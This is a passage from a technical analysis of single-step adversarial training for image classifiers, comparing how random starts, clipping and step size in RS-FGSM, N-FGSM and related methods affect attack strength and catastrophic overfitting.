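N-FGSM has the strongest opposing noise of all these methods. With its default settings, the noise in a coordinate can be up to twice as large as the step. If the noise is below −ε, which happens in a quarter of the coordinates, the step doesn't fully reverse it, and the coordinate ends on the opposite side of its clean value from the step's direction. The mean displacement is still exactly ε, because without clipping, noise in the direction of the step offsets noise against it. The noise doesn't reduce the size of the perturbation either, which is much larger than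 that of RS-FGSM, as de Jorge and colleagues point out.

Clipping N-FGSM's perturbation to the budget halves its mean displacement. Half of the coordinates then end at ε, and the other half are spread evenly between −ε and ε, averaging zero. The distribution of absolute changes is identical to that of RS-FGSM with a full step, so the two have the same mean absolute change and root mean square. They differ only in direction, with a mean displacement of 0.75ε for RS-FGSM and 0.5ε for clipped N-FGSM.

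De Jorge and colleagues used a measure that responds to this difference, which they call the effective step size. They generated one perturbation from the noise alone and another from the noise plus the step, clipped both in the same way, and divided the length of the difference between them by the length of the image. The effective step size always reflects the full step unless the perturbations are clipped, which shrinks it and makes the perturbation resemble random noise. Without the division by the image's length, the calculated root mean square difference is 0.82ε for RS-FGSM with a full step and 0.65ε for N-FGSM's noise and step with clipping. In the clipped N-FGSM case, the step adds nothing in a quarter of the coordinates, because the noise alone has already reached the limit in the step's direction.

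### When the noise changes the gradient's sign

All of these figures rest on the assumption that the noise in a coordinate is unrelated to the gradient sign there. The proof of Lemma 1 implicitly uses the same assumption. Andriushchenko and Flammarion acknowledge that the sign depends on the noise, and they treat the positive and negative cases separately, but in each case they still average over noise that is uniform on the whole interval from −ε to ε. That is correct only if the noise is independent of the sign.

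A loss with one coordinate shows what can go wrong. Suppose that

$$\ell(\delta) = g\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,\delta^2,$$

where g is the slope at the clean image and h is the curvature. At a noisy starting point η the slope is g + hη, which changes sign at η = −g/h. Let τ = |g|/(|h|ε) be the distance from the clean image to this turning point, as a fraction of the budget. If τ is at least 1, the turning point lies at or beyond the edge of the box, so the sign is the same for practically every draw and the formulas hold exactly. If τ is less than 1, a share (1 − τ)/2 of the noise draws lands beyond the turning point and reverses the step.

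With upward curvature (h > 0), the turning point is a minimum. Noise that crosses it arrives on a slope that rises in the direction the noise was already going, so the step follows the noise and the two reinforce each other. With downward curvature (h < 0), the turning point is a maximum. Noise that crosses it has gone past the peak, and the step turns back. For a step of ε followed by clipping, the mean displacements are

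$$\varepsilon\Big(1-\frac{\tau^2}{4}\Big)\ \text{for upward curvature}, \qquad \varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\tau^2}{4}\Big)\ \text{for downward curvature}.$$

Both expressions are calculated for this simple loss function, and both equal 0.75ε when τ = 1, which matches the RS-FGSM formula. When the clean image is exactly at the turning point, τ = 0. The mean displacement is then the full ε for upward curvature and 0.5ε for downward curvature, where the reduction is twice the usual 0.25ε.

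The curved loss used earlier to show how FGSM can miss the maximum has downward curvature and τ = 1/2. Its peak lies halfway between the clean image and the edge. With ε = 8/255, a quarter of the noise draws fall beyond 4/255, and for these the gradient correctly points back toward the peak. But a step of 8/255 carries the image past the peak to somewhere between −4/255 and 0, where the loss is lower than at the clean image. The mean displacement, measured along the sign at the noisy point, is 4.5/255 instead of the 6/255 that independence would give.

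Reversing the curvature gives a mean displacement of 7.5/255 but does not make the attack reliable. The loss now has its minimum at −4/255, and when the noise is below that value, the step moves the coordinate to the edge at −8/255. This counts as a full displacement because the coordinate has moved as far as possible along the gradient sign at the noisy point, but the loss at that edge is no higher than at the clean image. The large increase is at the opposite edge, where plain FGSM would have moved the coordinate.

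The same loss also shows that Lemma 1 does not guarantee a reduction in expected size for every loss, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe the reduction as guaranteed. When τ = 0 and the curvature is upward, RS-FGSM with a full step moves the coordinate by exactly ε on practically every draw, so there is no reduction. With downward curvature, the root mean square is 0.58ε, compared with the lemma's 0.82ε. Clipping guarantees, for any loss, that an RS-FGSM perturbation is no larger than an FGSM perturbation that moves every coordinate by ε.

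Downward curvature along the step does occur in real training. In *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) measured how much the attack changed the loss while they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Without a random start, the attack lowered the loss. To first order, an FGSM step always raises the loss, so the loss must have curved downward somewhere along the step. With a random start, the attack raised the loss about as much as in multi-step training, although it still sometimes failed.

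Chen and colleagues concluded that the step was too long for such an uneven loss. In the one-coordinate example, where the loss curves downward, a step raises it only if the step is shorter than twice the distance to the peak. Teymourian and colleagues use the same kind of quadratic model for the whole image. If the model curves downward, there is a best step length, but if it curves upward, the point of zero slope is a minimum, so they choose the longest step they allow.

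An image has thousands of coordinates, which makes the independence assumption more plausible than the one-coordinate example suggests. In the quadratic model, the gradient in coordinate i at the noisy image is

$$g_i + \sum_j H_{ij}\,\eta_j,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The noise in coordinate i contributes a single term of this sum, and the noise in all other coordinates contributes the rest. Suppose that the entries in a row of H have similar magnitudes. For a CIFAR-10 image, the term from coordinate i is then at most about 3% of the typical contribution from the other 3,071. The noise may reverse many signs, but the noise in any one coordinate has little influence on the sign there, so the average displacement stays close to the formula. The assumption would fail if the diagonal entries of H were far larger than the others, because each coordinate would then behave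 much like the one-coordinate loss.

Gradient signs that change with the noise are still a problem even when the displacement formula holds. MultiGrad, a single-step method from Golgooni and colleagues, addresses this. As Teymourian and colleagues describe it, the method makes several copies of a batch, usually three, gives each its own random start, and moves only the coordinates where every copy has the same gradient sign. With three copies, a coordinate whose sign is as random as a coin toss would be moved only a quarter of the time. The extra copies increase the computation and memory that training needs.

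Unstable signs also make the displacement depend on whether it is measured along the gradient signs at the clean image or at the noisy one. RS-FGSM follows the signs at the noisy image, and its mean displacement along them is 6.875/255 at the recommended step. If a share p of the signs differs between the two images, independently of the noise in each coordinate, the mean displacement along the clean image's signs is 1 − 2p times as large. It falls to 5.5/255 if one sign in ten differs, and to zero if half of them do, even though the perturbation's size and its displacement along the noisy image's signs stay the same.

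In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's plain FGSM run, the average cosine similarity between the gradients at the clean and the noisy image was 0.95 before the collapse and 0.05 after it. Before the collapse, the signs of the two gradients probably agreed in most coordinates where the gradient was large, so it made little difference which gradient the step was compared with. In a collapsed network, a step from a noisy starting point can cover its full expected distance and still hardly follow the gradient at the clean image.

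## Whether the random start weakens the attack

RS-FGSM moves an image less far along the gradient signs than plain FGSM does. Zhao and colleagues argue that this makes RS-FGSM a weaker attack, and that networks trained on it end up less robust. Their argument has four premises:

1. The random noise partly opposes the gradient step, so the two partly cancel.
2. When a limit applies to the total, the average perturbation becomes smaller.
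3. The attack therefore fools the network less often.
4. A network that trains on a weaker attack becomes less robust.

They support the argument with two measurements at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Average perturbation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 48.48% |
| RS-FGSM, step 8/255 | 6/255 | 42.36% |
| RS-FGSM, step 10/255 | 6.875/255 | 45.10% |

The success rates come from a single ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, a multi-step method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

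### Noise, clipping and the average perturbation

The noise opposes the step in about half of the coordinates, but as the four-pixel example showed, this lowers the mean displacement only if the perturbation is then clipped to its limit. Zhao and colleagues call the opposition the main reason for the weaker attack and treat the limit as a further condition, although the mean would not fall without it.

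De Jorge and colleagues prove that, at the usual settings, N-FGSM's perturbations, which are not clipped, have a larger expected squared length than FGSM's, and that RS-FGSM's have a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues write that leaving N-FGSM's total perturbation unlimited preserves the attack's strength, but they object that perturbations of up to 24/255 lower accuracy on clean images. Schwinn and colleagues added their unclipped noise to find stronger perturbations.

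The displacement formula gives averages of 6/255 and 6.875/255 for almost any network, so finding out whether a particular network has become harder to fool requires attacking it.

### The test on a TRADES-trained network

On the TRADES-trained network, the random start lowered the success rate by 6.1 points with the shorter step and by 3.4 points with the longer one. If Zhao and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the sampling error of each rate is about half a point, so both drops are too large to be chance.

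The drop is also roughly proportional to the lost displacement. The success rates seem to count every misclassified image, even those the network gets wrong without an attack. In the same paper's comparison of training methods, a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 misclassified 19.29% of clean images and 47.56% of images under FGSM, which is close to the 48.48% in the table. Subtracting the clean error rate from the table's success rates leaves 29.2 points for FGSM, 23.1 for RS-FGSM with the shorter step and 25.8 with the longer one. RS-FGSM thus kept about 79% of FGSM's effect with 75% of its displacement at the shorter step, and about 88% of the effect with 86% of the displacement at the longer one. The calculation is rough because the two sets of figures may come from different training runs.

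This result is to be expected in a network that behaves smoothly. The TRADES-trained network in the comparison had 52.44% accuracy under FGSM, 49.67% under ten steps of PGD and 48.98% under fifty. A single step from the clean image therefore lowered accuracy almost as much as fifty smaller ones, so the gradient at the clean image already gave a good attack direction. Computing the gradient at a noisy point could improve that direction little, too little to compensate for the shorter displacement.

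Zhao and colleagues did not test plain FGSM with a step of 6/255, which has the same mean displacement as RS-FGSM with a step of 8/255 but no noise. Comparing the two would have separated the effect of a shorter displacement from any effect of the noise on the gradient.

### From a weaker attack to a less robust network

Neither measurement involves training on the attacks, so any link between attack strength and training outcome is an inference. That inference could be wrong, because a network may learn to defeat an attack during training without becoming robust. Zhao and colleagues do train networks elsewhere in the paper, but mainly to test a method that adapts the step size to the noise.

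Plain FGSM is a counterexample. It has the highest success rate in the table, but in Zhao and colleagues' own run with it, the network lost almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks after 20 epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got better robustness from FGSM with a shortened step than with the full one.

Attack strength still matters among runs that do not collapse. Wong and colleagues conceded that RS-FGSM with a step of ε could look too weak for training, and increasing the step to 1.25ε improved their result by two points. Wang and Zhang (2018) found a larger difference in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, where they trained a wide 28-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several single-step attacks at ε = 8/255. One of these attacks steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. With random starts, it was weaker than ordinary FGSM, leaving another network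 at 79.8% accuracy rather than 63.6%. Training on it gave 34.1% accuracy under a seven-step attack, compared with 46.4% for training on FGSM with a random start. Wang and Zhang suspected that the weak training attack caused the lower accuracy.

A small difference in attack strength may not affect the trained network's robustness. Wang and Zhang also compared two multi-step training attacks, one with seven steps of 2/255 and one with two steps of 8/255. The two-step attack was weaker by about two to three points on both of the resulting networks, but under a 100-step attack the networks scored 47.2% and 46.2%, which is practically a tie. So the fourth premise is plausible for a much weaker attack, but we can't infer from a difference of 3 to 6 points in attack success on one fixed network how much robustness RS-FGSM training loses, or whether it loses any.

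### Networks on which a random step strengthens the attack

Tramèr and colleagues introduced the random step because they expected the opposite effect. They attacked five ImageNet networks with a budget of 16/256, using 10,000 test images. Three had no adversarial training, and the other two had trained on the least-likely-class attack. The table gives the percentage of images each network misclassified when the attack took the full step from the clean image, when it first used half the budget on random signs, and when it took two gradient steps.

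| Network | One step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step strengthened the attack on all five networks. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean images. The plain single step added only 4.6 percentage points to that error rate, while the attack with the random step added 42.8. Judged by displacement alone, the attack should have become weaker, because with the random step it moves an image only half as far along the gradient signs as the full single step does.

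On the same network, one random step followed by one gradient step caused more misclassifications than two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's gradients near the image were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. In this effect, known as gradient masking, harmful perturbations still exist but the gradient no longer points towards them.

Results from their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, support this explanation. Some of the training attacks come from other, fixed networks, so the network in training cannot weaken them by distorting its own gradients. After this training, two gradient steps again make a stronger attack than a random step followed by a gradient step.

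The five networks trained on FGSM itself were small MNIST classifiers. A random step raised the error of four of them, from 2.2% to 14.8%, 3.7% to 17.1%, 4.3% to 40.6% and 25.5% to 47.5%. The fifth network's error went from 11.6% to 11.1%. It had an input dropout layer, which randomly blanks out part of each image during training. The network whose error rose from 4.3% to 40.6% had the same design without that layer. Dropout seems to have kept the gradient informative, so the random step did not strengthen the attack.

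One MNIST result fits this account less well. The network whose error rose from 25.5% to 47.5% was fully connected, and Tramèr and colleagues describe it as very close to linear after training. If its loss had been truly linear, the random step could only have weakened the attack.

On the five MNIST networks without adversarial training, the random step made little difference, with changes between −1.6 and +5.0 points. Because the gains were larger on undefended ImageNet networks, Tramèr and colleagues suggested that a loss is generally less smooth close to the data. That may be right, but their attack both computed the gradient at a different point and halved the gradient step, and a shorter step can help by itself on a curved loss.

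The benefit also disappeared when they computed a perturbation on one network and used it against another; the random step then made the attack less effective. This is probably because the noise helps an attacker get around the distorted gradients of one network, which is of little use against a different one.

### The same attack on both kinds of network

Tramèr and colleagues split the budget between noise and step, whereas Zhao and colleagues clipped the sum, so the difference in attacks could explain their opposite results. Wang and Zhang's experiment shows that this can't be the whole explanation. They used both FGSM and RS-FGSM with a step of ε to attack six networks that differed only in the attack used to train them. The table shows each network's accuracy. The "most confusing class" is the wrong class to which the network gives the highest probability.

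| Training attack | Clean images | FGSM | RS-FGSM | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.2% | 99.1% | 68.6% | 0.0% |
| Least likely class | 92.6% | 97.9% | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Most confusing class | 86.4% | 70.7% | 73.0% | 37.6% |
| FGSM, random start | 89.8% | 55.8% | 63.6% | 46.4% |
| Least likely class, random start | 91.4% | 46.6% | 56.6% | 34.1% |
| Most confusing class, random start | 89.9% | 62.6% | 70.2% | 46.8% |

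The random start made the single-step attack stronger on the two networks whose accuracy fell to zero under a seven-step attack, and weaker on the four that kept some robustness. One of those four had trained without a random start, so the effect depends on the state of the network and not on whether it trained with noise.

RS-FGSM was stronger only relative to FGSM. The FGSM-trained network still classified 68.6% of images correctly under RS-FGSM, which is more than it did on clean images. Its accuracy under FGSM was even higher, which Wang and Zhang attribute to label leaking, in which the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation and the network learns to infer the label from it. The noise disturbed that signal but did not make the attack successful.

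The random start weakened the attack on the three networks trained with a random start about as much as it did on Zhao and colleagues' network. Measured by the drop from clean accuracy, RS-FGSM kept 72% to 78% of FGSM's effect on these three networks, with 75% of its displacement. It kept 85% of the effect on the network trained on the most confusing class without noise. Misclassifications need not be proportional to displacement, so the close match between effect and displacement may be partly luck, but it suggests the same cause for the weakening on both sets of networks.

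A random start weakens the attack less when the attack takes more steps. On the three networks trained with a random start, it weakened the seven-step attack by 1.6 to 1.9 points and the single-step attack by 7.6 to 10.0 points. Later steps can recover the distance lost to the noise.

### When a better gradient makes up for the shorter move

A simple calculation shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose that one pattern of signs raises the loss most, and that a share q of the gradient signs at the clean image agree with it. FGSM then makes net progress of ε(2q − 1) per coordinate, because wrong signs undo right ones. If the share at the noisy image is q′, and the wrong signs are unrelated to the noise, RS-FGSM with a full step makes progress of 0.75ε(2q′ − 1). The random start therefore strengthens the attack only if

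$$2q' - 1 \;>\; \tfrac{4}{3}\,(2q-1).$$

If 60% of the signs at the clean image are right, a little more than 63% must be right at the noisy image for the attack to be as strong. Above 87.5% at the clean image, a random start with a full step can only weaken the attack, even if every sign at the noisy image is right. The calculation counts all coordinates equally and assumes a single best pattern, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

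In a collapsed network, the gradient may even point in the wrong direction for an attack. In the one that Teymourian and colleagues examined, a step of 6/255 against the gradient signs reduced accuracy sharply, but a step of the same size along them did not. Noise that opposes the attack step is therefore not a disadvantage in itself in such a network.

The same network can change from one condition to the other during training, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion's did when it collapsed. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a similar change in a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, but not with PGD.

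A random start therefore weakens the single-step attack on networks with reliable gradients, including networks from multi-step training and from single-step training that has not collapsed. It strengthens the attack on most networks whose gradients single-step training has distorted. On undefended networks, it strengthens the attack moderately on ImageNet and has mixed effects on MNIST. Zhao and colleagues are thus probably right that a network in a successful RS-FGSM run trains on a weaker attack than FGSM would produce against the same weights.

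## Why a random start helps training: variety or smaller perturbations

The random start usually weakens the attack on a network that has not collapsed, yet RS-FGSM can train a robust network at ε = 8/255, where plain FGSM fails. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. Wong and colleagues argued that the noise helps by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that it helps merely by making them smaller, because a single gradient step is more reliable over a shorter distance.

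Under the variety hypothesis, plain FGSM fails because it trains only on the corners of the box, and noise helps by spreading the training examples into the interior. Wong and colleagues also concluded that the training attack doesn't have to be strong.

The noise adds only modest variety. If the gradient signs stay the same, two RS-FGSM perturbations of the same image at the recommended step of 1.25ε have a calculated cosine similarity of about 0.94, compared with exactly 1 for two FGSM perturbations.

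### Why a smaller perturbation might help

Andriushchenko and Flammarion start from the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta,$$

where g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. FGSM maximises the linear term and ignores the quadratic one. If the curvature in every direction is at most λ in absolute value, the ignored term is at most ½λ‖δ‖₂², so it shrinks with the square of the perturbation's length. By Lemma 1, the mean squared length of an RS-FGSM perturbation at the recommended step is 79% of FGSM's. The bound on the error therefore falls by 21%, while the linear gain falls by only 14%.

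Piecewise linear networks have no useful second derivatives, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured the error of the linear approximation directly on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. They took perturbations that changed every coordinate by 8/255 and set increasing fractions of the coordinates to zero, which shortened the perturbation without changing its largest coordinate. The error depended strongly on the length, both for FGSM perturbations and for random corners, and was much higher for FGSM. Both results held for an ordinary network and a PGD-trained one.

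The Taylor argument uses the perturbation's length from the clean image, but RS-FGSM computes its gradient at the noisy image. The linear approximation starts there, so the distance from the noisy image to the final one is arguably more relevant. Each coordinate moves by α unless it first reaches the edge of the ε-ball, and its distance to that edge is uniform between 0 and 2ε. With a = α/ε, the mean squared distance per coordinate is ε²(a² − a³/3). At the recommended step, the root mean square is about 7.6/255, compared with 7.1/255 from the clean image and 8/255 for FGSM. The error bound is then only 9% lower than FGSM's, so the random start improves the approximation less than Lemma 1 suggests.

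### Training on corners only

To test the variety hypothesis, Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the interior points from multi-step training. They ran a ten-step PGD attack, moved every coordinate of the resulting perturbation to −ε or ε, and trained on that corner. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with five seeds, this reached 50.64 ± 0.23% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48 ± 0.20% for ordinary ten-step PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM training. They concluded that variety is not crucial, and that robust training depends on using several steps to find a corner with a sufficiently high loss.

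The experiment refutes the broad claim that adversarial training has to cover the whole box. It is weaker evidence about single-step training, because ten-step training does not collapse at this radius anyway. Noise might still protect single-step training from a failure that ten-step training avoids by other means.

Moving the PGD perturbations to the corners probably also removed little variety in size, since Wong and colleagues had found that PGD perturbations for a robust network already lie mostly near −ε and ε. The choice of corner can still vary, because it depends on gradients from ten different points.

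### A shorter step without noise

If the noise helps only by shrinking the perturbation, FGSM with a shorter step and no noise should do equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose a step of 7/255, which is close to the root mean square of RS-FGSM at its recommended settings. They again used five seeds, with early stopping for every method:

| Training attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35 ± 1.74% |
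| FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35 ± 0.48% |
| RS-FGSM, step 10/255 | 45.60 ± 0.19% |

Shortening the step by an eighth gained nine points. The remaining difference from RS-FGSM is about as large as its standard error across seeds. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also reports that FGSM with a step of 4/255 does not collapse. Noise is therefore unnecessary if the step is short enough.

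The match at 7/255 does not show which measure of perturbation size matters, because the step is close to both the mean displacement of RS-FGSM (6.875/255) and its root mean square (7.1/255). The two measures are further apart for R+FGSM. With an even split at ε = 8/255, its mean displacement is 4/255 and its root mean square is 5.7/255, so comparing it with noiseless steps of both lengths would distinguish them better.

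Another difficulty is that early stopping keeps the network as it was just before a collapse, so the table shows how robust the networks became, but not whether they would have stayed robust. FGSM with a step of 7/255 is the same as plain FGSM with a budget of 7/255. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, plain FGSM training works without early stopping only up to a budget of 6/255, while RS-FGSM works up to 9/255. The next table compares those limits with the calculated perturbation sizes, in units of 1/255. The spread is the standard deviation of the displacement across coordinates.

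| Training attack | Mean displacement | Root mean square | Spread | Outcome without early stopping | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Robust | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| FGSM, ε = 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | Beyond the working range | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| RS-FGSM, ε = 9, step 11.25 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 2.0 | Robust | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| RS-FGSM, ε = 10, step 12.5 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 2.2 | Collapsed | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
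| RS-FGSM, ε = 8, step 12 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 1.0 | Collapsed | Wong and colleagues |

RS-FGSM at ε = 9/255 produces larger perturbations than FGSM at 7/255 by either measure, yet it remained robust. Smaller perturbations cannot explain this result, so the noise seems to let training tolerate larger ones. The run at ε = 8/255 with a step of 12/255 also supports this, because it collapsed even though its perturbations, which had half the spread, were smaller than those at ε = 9/255. That comparison is weaker because the two papers used different learning rates, and small changes in set-up can move the point of collapse.

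Matching results after 30 epochs also don't show how long each method could train before collapsing. Jia and colleagues found in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) that a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 but did not prevent it.

Two-step training more clearly supports the view that noise matters because it affects the size of the perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with two PGD steps at ε = 8/255, again with five seeds. Starting from the clean image with steps of ε/2 gave 48.43 ± 0.40%. A uniform random start with the same steps lowered this to 45.06 ± 0.44%, and doubling the step length brought it back to 48.07 ± 0.52%.

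If the gradient signs agree in both steps, the random start with short steps reduces the mean displacement from 8/255 to 6/255. With the longer steps, every coordinate reaches the edge despite the noise. The noise therefore caused a loss of 3.4 points when it reduced the displacement and almost no loss when it did not. Zhao and colleagues expected this kind of loss from a weaker attack. But none of these settings collapsed on average, so the experiment does not test whether noise prevents collapse.

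### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion connected the size of the perturbation to collapse through local linearity. They measured it by gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradients at a clean image and at a random point in the box around it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y;\theta),\; \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\big], \qquad \eta_i \text{ uniform in } [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon].$$

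The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the box and 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular. In the plain FGSM run described earlier, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch in which the network collapsed.

Alignment is high before training, and was 0.85 in a newly initialised ResNet-18. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that for a random network with one convolutional layer, alignment is at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and image patches, however large the noise. FGSM is therefore a good attack when training begins, and the distortion that makes it fail develops during training.

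The small network with four filters shows how alignment can disappear. Its filters feed into units that output zero for negative inputs, so an image patch affects the gradient only where the filter's response is positive. On clean images, the edge-detecting filter's responses were mostly negative. Random noise made nearly half of them positive, which added many new terms to the gradient.

For a single filter with equal output weights, the alignment is the number of patches active in both the clean and noisy images, divided by the geometric mean of the numbers active in each. If one patch in a hundred is active in the clean image, and noise raises that to fifty, including the original one, the alignment is 1/√50, or about 0.14. The trained network had an alignment of 0.08 with the edge-detecting filter and 0.71 without it.

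A fall in alignment at the moment of collapse does not establish that one causes the other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore intervened on it with GradAlign, a penalty that they added to the FGSM training loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y;\theta),\; \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\big].$$

The weight λ was 0.2 at ε = 8/255. The penalty depends only on the directions of the gradients, not their size. Two existing penalties were also tried with FGSM. One penalises the squared length of the gradient at the clean image. The other, CURE, penalises the squared difference between the gradients at the clean image and at its FGSM perturbation. All runs below used CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and five seeds, without early stopping.

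| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% |
| RS-FGSM | 84.32% | 45.10% |
| FGSM with gradient-length penalty | 77.47% | 46.69% |
| FGSM with CURE | 80.20% | 47.25% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.15% | 48.43% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88% | 50.04% |

These results test the variety hypothesis more directly than the corner experiment does, because they come from single-step training. The three penalised FGSM methods train on corners, which perturb every coordinate by the full 8/255. GradAlign computes gradients at random interior points, but the gradient-length penalty uses only the clean image, and CURE uses only the clean image and its FGSM corner. Single-step training can therefore succeed without noise, interior points or a smaller perturbation if something else keeps the gradients reliable.

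GradAlign is slow because it differentiates through the gradients themselves, and training took about three times as long as with FGSM. Two-step PGD needs only three passes per batch, compared with FGSM's two, and was slightly more robust at this radius, so GradAlign's extra training time isn't worthwhile there. GradAlign did better at ε = 16/255, where it reached 28.88% robust accuracy, while two-step PGD averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

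### Epsilon overfitting

In 2026, Teymourian and colleagues proposed a different form of the variety hypothesis. They use the term "epsilon overfitting" for when a network performs well against some perturbation sizes and badly against others in the same direction. They attribute it to training on perturbations that have a fixed, fairly large size and vary little in direction. The network can then lower its loss in the narrow region that the attack reaches and leave the rest of the box unprotected.

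They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 against attacks of other sizes. The table gives accuracy after training with plain FGSM and with RS-FGSM.

| Size of test attack | FGSM-trained, FGSM attack | FGSM-trained, PGD attack | RS-FGSM-trained, FGSM attack | RS-FGSM-trained, PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 72.47% | 71.76% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.77% | 62.72% |
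| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 49.29% | 41.89% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 38.17% | 24.40% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 30.17% | 10.64% |

The FGSM-trained network was far more accurate against a step of 5/255 than against a shorter step of 3/255, which would be impossible if the loss simply rose along the step. Its accuracy had already fallen to 58% at 9/255, just above the usual training size of 8/255. So the network had learned to resist a range of step sizes, and its accuracy need not peak exactly at the training size. In further experiments, larger training sizes moved the peak to larger steps, and smaller ones made it sharper.

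Teymourian and colleagues found the same pattern on other datasets, including two collections of medical images. Their plots of the loss after a collapse showed a bump near the clean image that flattened farther along the FGSM direction. Ordinary training also distorted the loss around the clean image, but the distortion had no consistent shape.

These measurements describe a collapsed network well, but they do not show that a fixed size caused the collapse. A network trained with ten-step PGD declined much as the RS-FGSM network did, from 70.87% to 31.47% under FGSM, so the steady decline is not specific to noise. Plain FGSM also uses a single fixed size, and it does not collapse when the step is short enough. A fixed size is therefore harmful only when it is also large. Teymourian and colleagues acknowledge this in their definition, so their account includes part of the magnitude hypothesis.

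### Does a random start vary the size?

Teymourian and colleagues argue that their account extends to random starts because noise varies the size of the training perturbation and so keeps the attack out of regions that only appear robust. They object that the magnitude hypothesis cannot explain the success of N-FGSM, whose perturbations are larger than FGSM's. They also point out that in d dimensions, noise k times as wide fills a volume kᵈ times as large, an enormous increase when d is 3,072.

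However, volume is a poor measure of how much the perturbation's size varies, because independent noise in thousands of coordinates averages out. At the recommended step and ε = 8/255, the RS-FGSM displacement has a standard deviation of 1.8/255 across coordinates, but its mean over a CIFAR-10 image has a standard deviation of only about 0.03/255 across draws if the gradient signs stay the same. Each draw therefore moves the image by an average of almost exactly 6.9/255 per coordinate along the gradient signs, well above the 3/255 at which the FGSM-trained network was vulnerable.

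The random start varies the perturbation at right angles to the gradient signs, and it can change the signs themselves. If variety protects RS-FGSM, it probably does so in one of these ways rather than by varying the distance along the attack direction, which would require drawing a single step length for the whole image.

An ablation of SORA, an adaptive training method from Teymourian and colleagues, tests variety between coordinates more directly. SORA draws a separate random step length for each coordinate. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, removing this draw lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the rule that adapts the maximum step length lowered it to 17.23%. The ablation apparently kept SORA's random start, so some variety remained. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that training stays stable because step lengths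 vary between coordinates.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) tested variety in direction by computing two perturbations for the same image and weights. They defined diversity as one minus the cosine similarity of the two perturbations. Diversity is zero for FGSM and positive for RS-FGSM. They then compared RS-FGSM with a series of modified versions. Training collapsed earlier with stronger modifications, although diversity before the collapse was almost the same in every version. After the collapse, diversity rose to nearly 1.

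Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli rejected the hypothesis that high diversity prevents catastrophic overfitting. Their result shows that a given level of diversity does not guarantee stability, but it cannot show that diversity has no effect, because the versions had nearly the same diversity before they collapsed. The test also used cosine similarity, which ignores length, so it does not address epsilon overfitting.

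Random masking is another way to vary the attack. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that hiding a random subset of pixels during attack generation stabilises FGSM training, which collapses as usual without masking. This result may not separate variety from size either. If masking makes the gradient zero at the hidden pixels, the FGSM step leaves those pixels unchanged, so the perturbation is smaller as well as more varied.

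### Recovery from a collapse

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* offers a third explanation, that the random start helps a network recover once its gradients begin to point the attack in the wrong direction. With noise, the attack may still find a harmful direction, and training on the resulting examples can restore the network's robustness. In the experiment described earlier, FGSM without noise recovered repeatedly with a few PGD batches, while the RS-FGSM run collapsed after about 15,000 batches.

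This explanation fits the evidence that a random step strengthens attacks on networks with distorted gradients. The experiment shows that occasional PGD batches can replace the noise, but it does not show that noise works by causing recovery. When Wong and colleagues trained with RS-FGSM and a step of 2ε, gradients from noisy points did not produce a lasting recovery.

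## Larger noise without clipping

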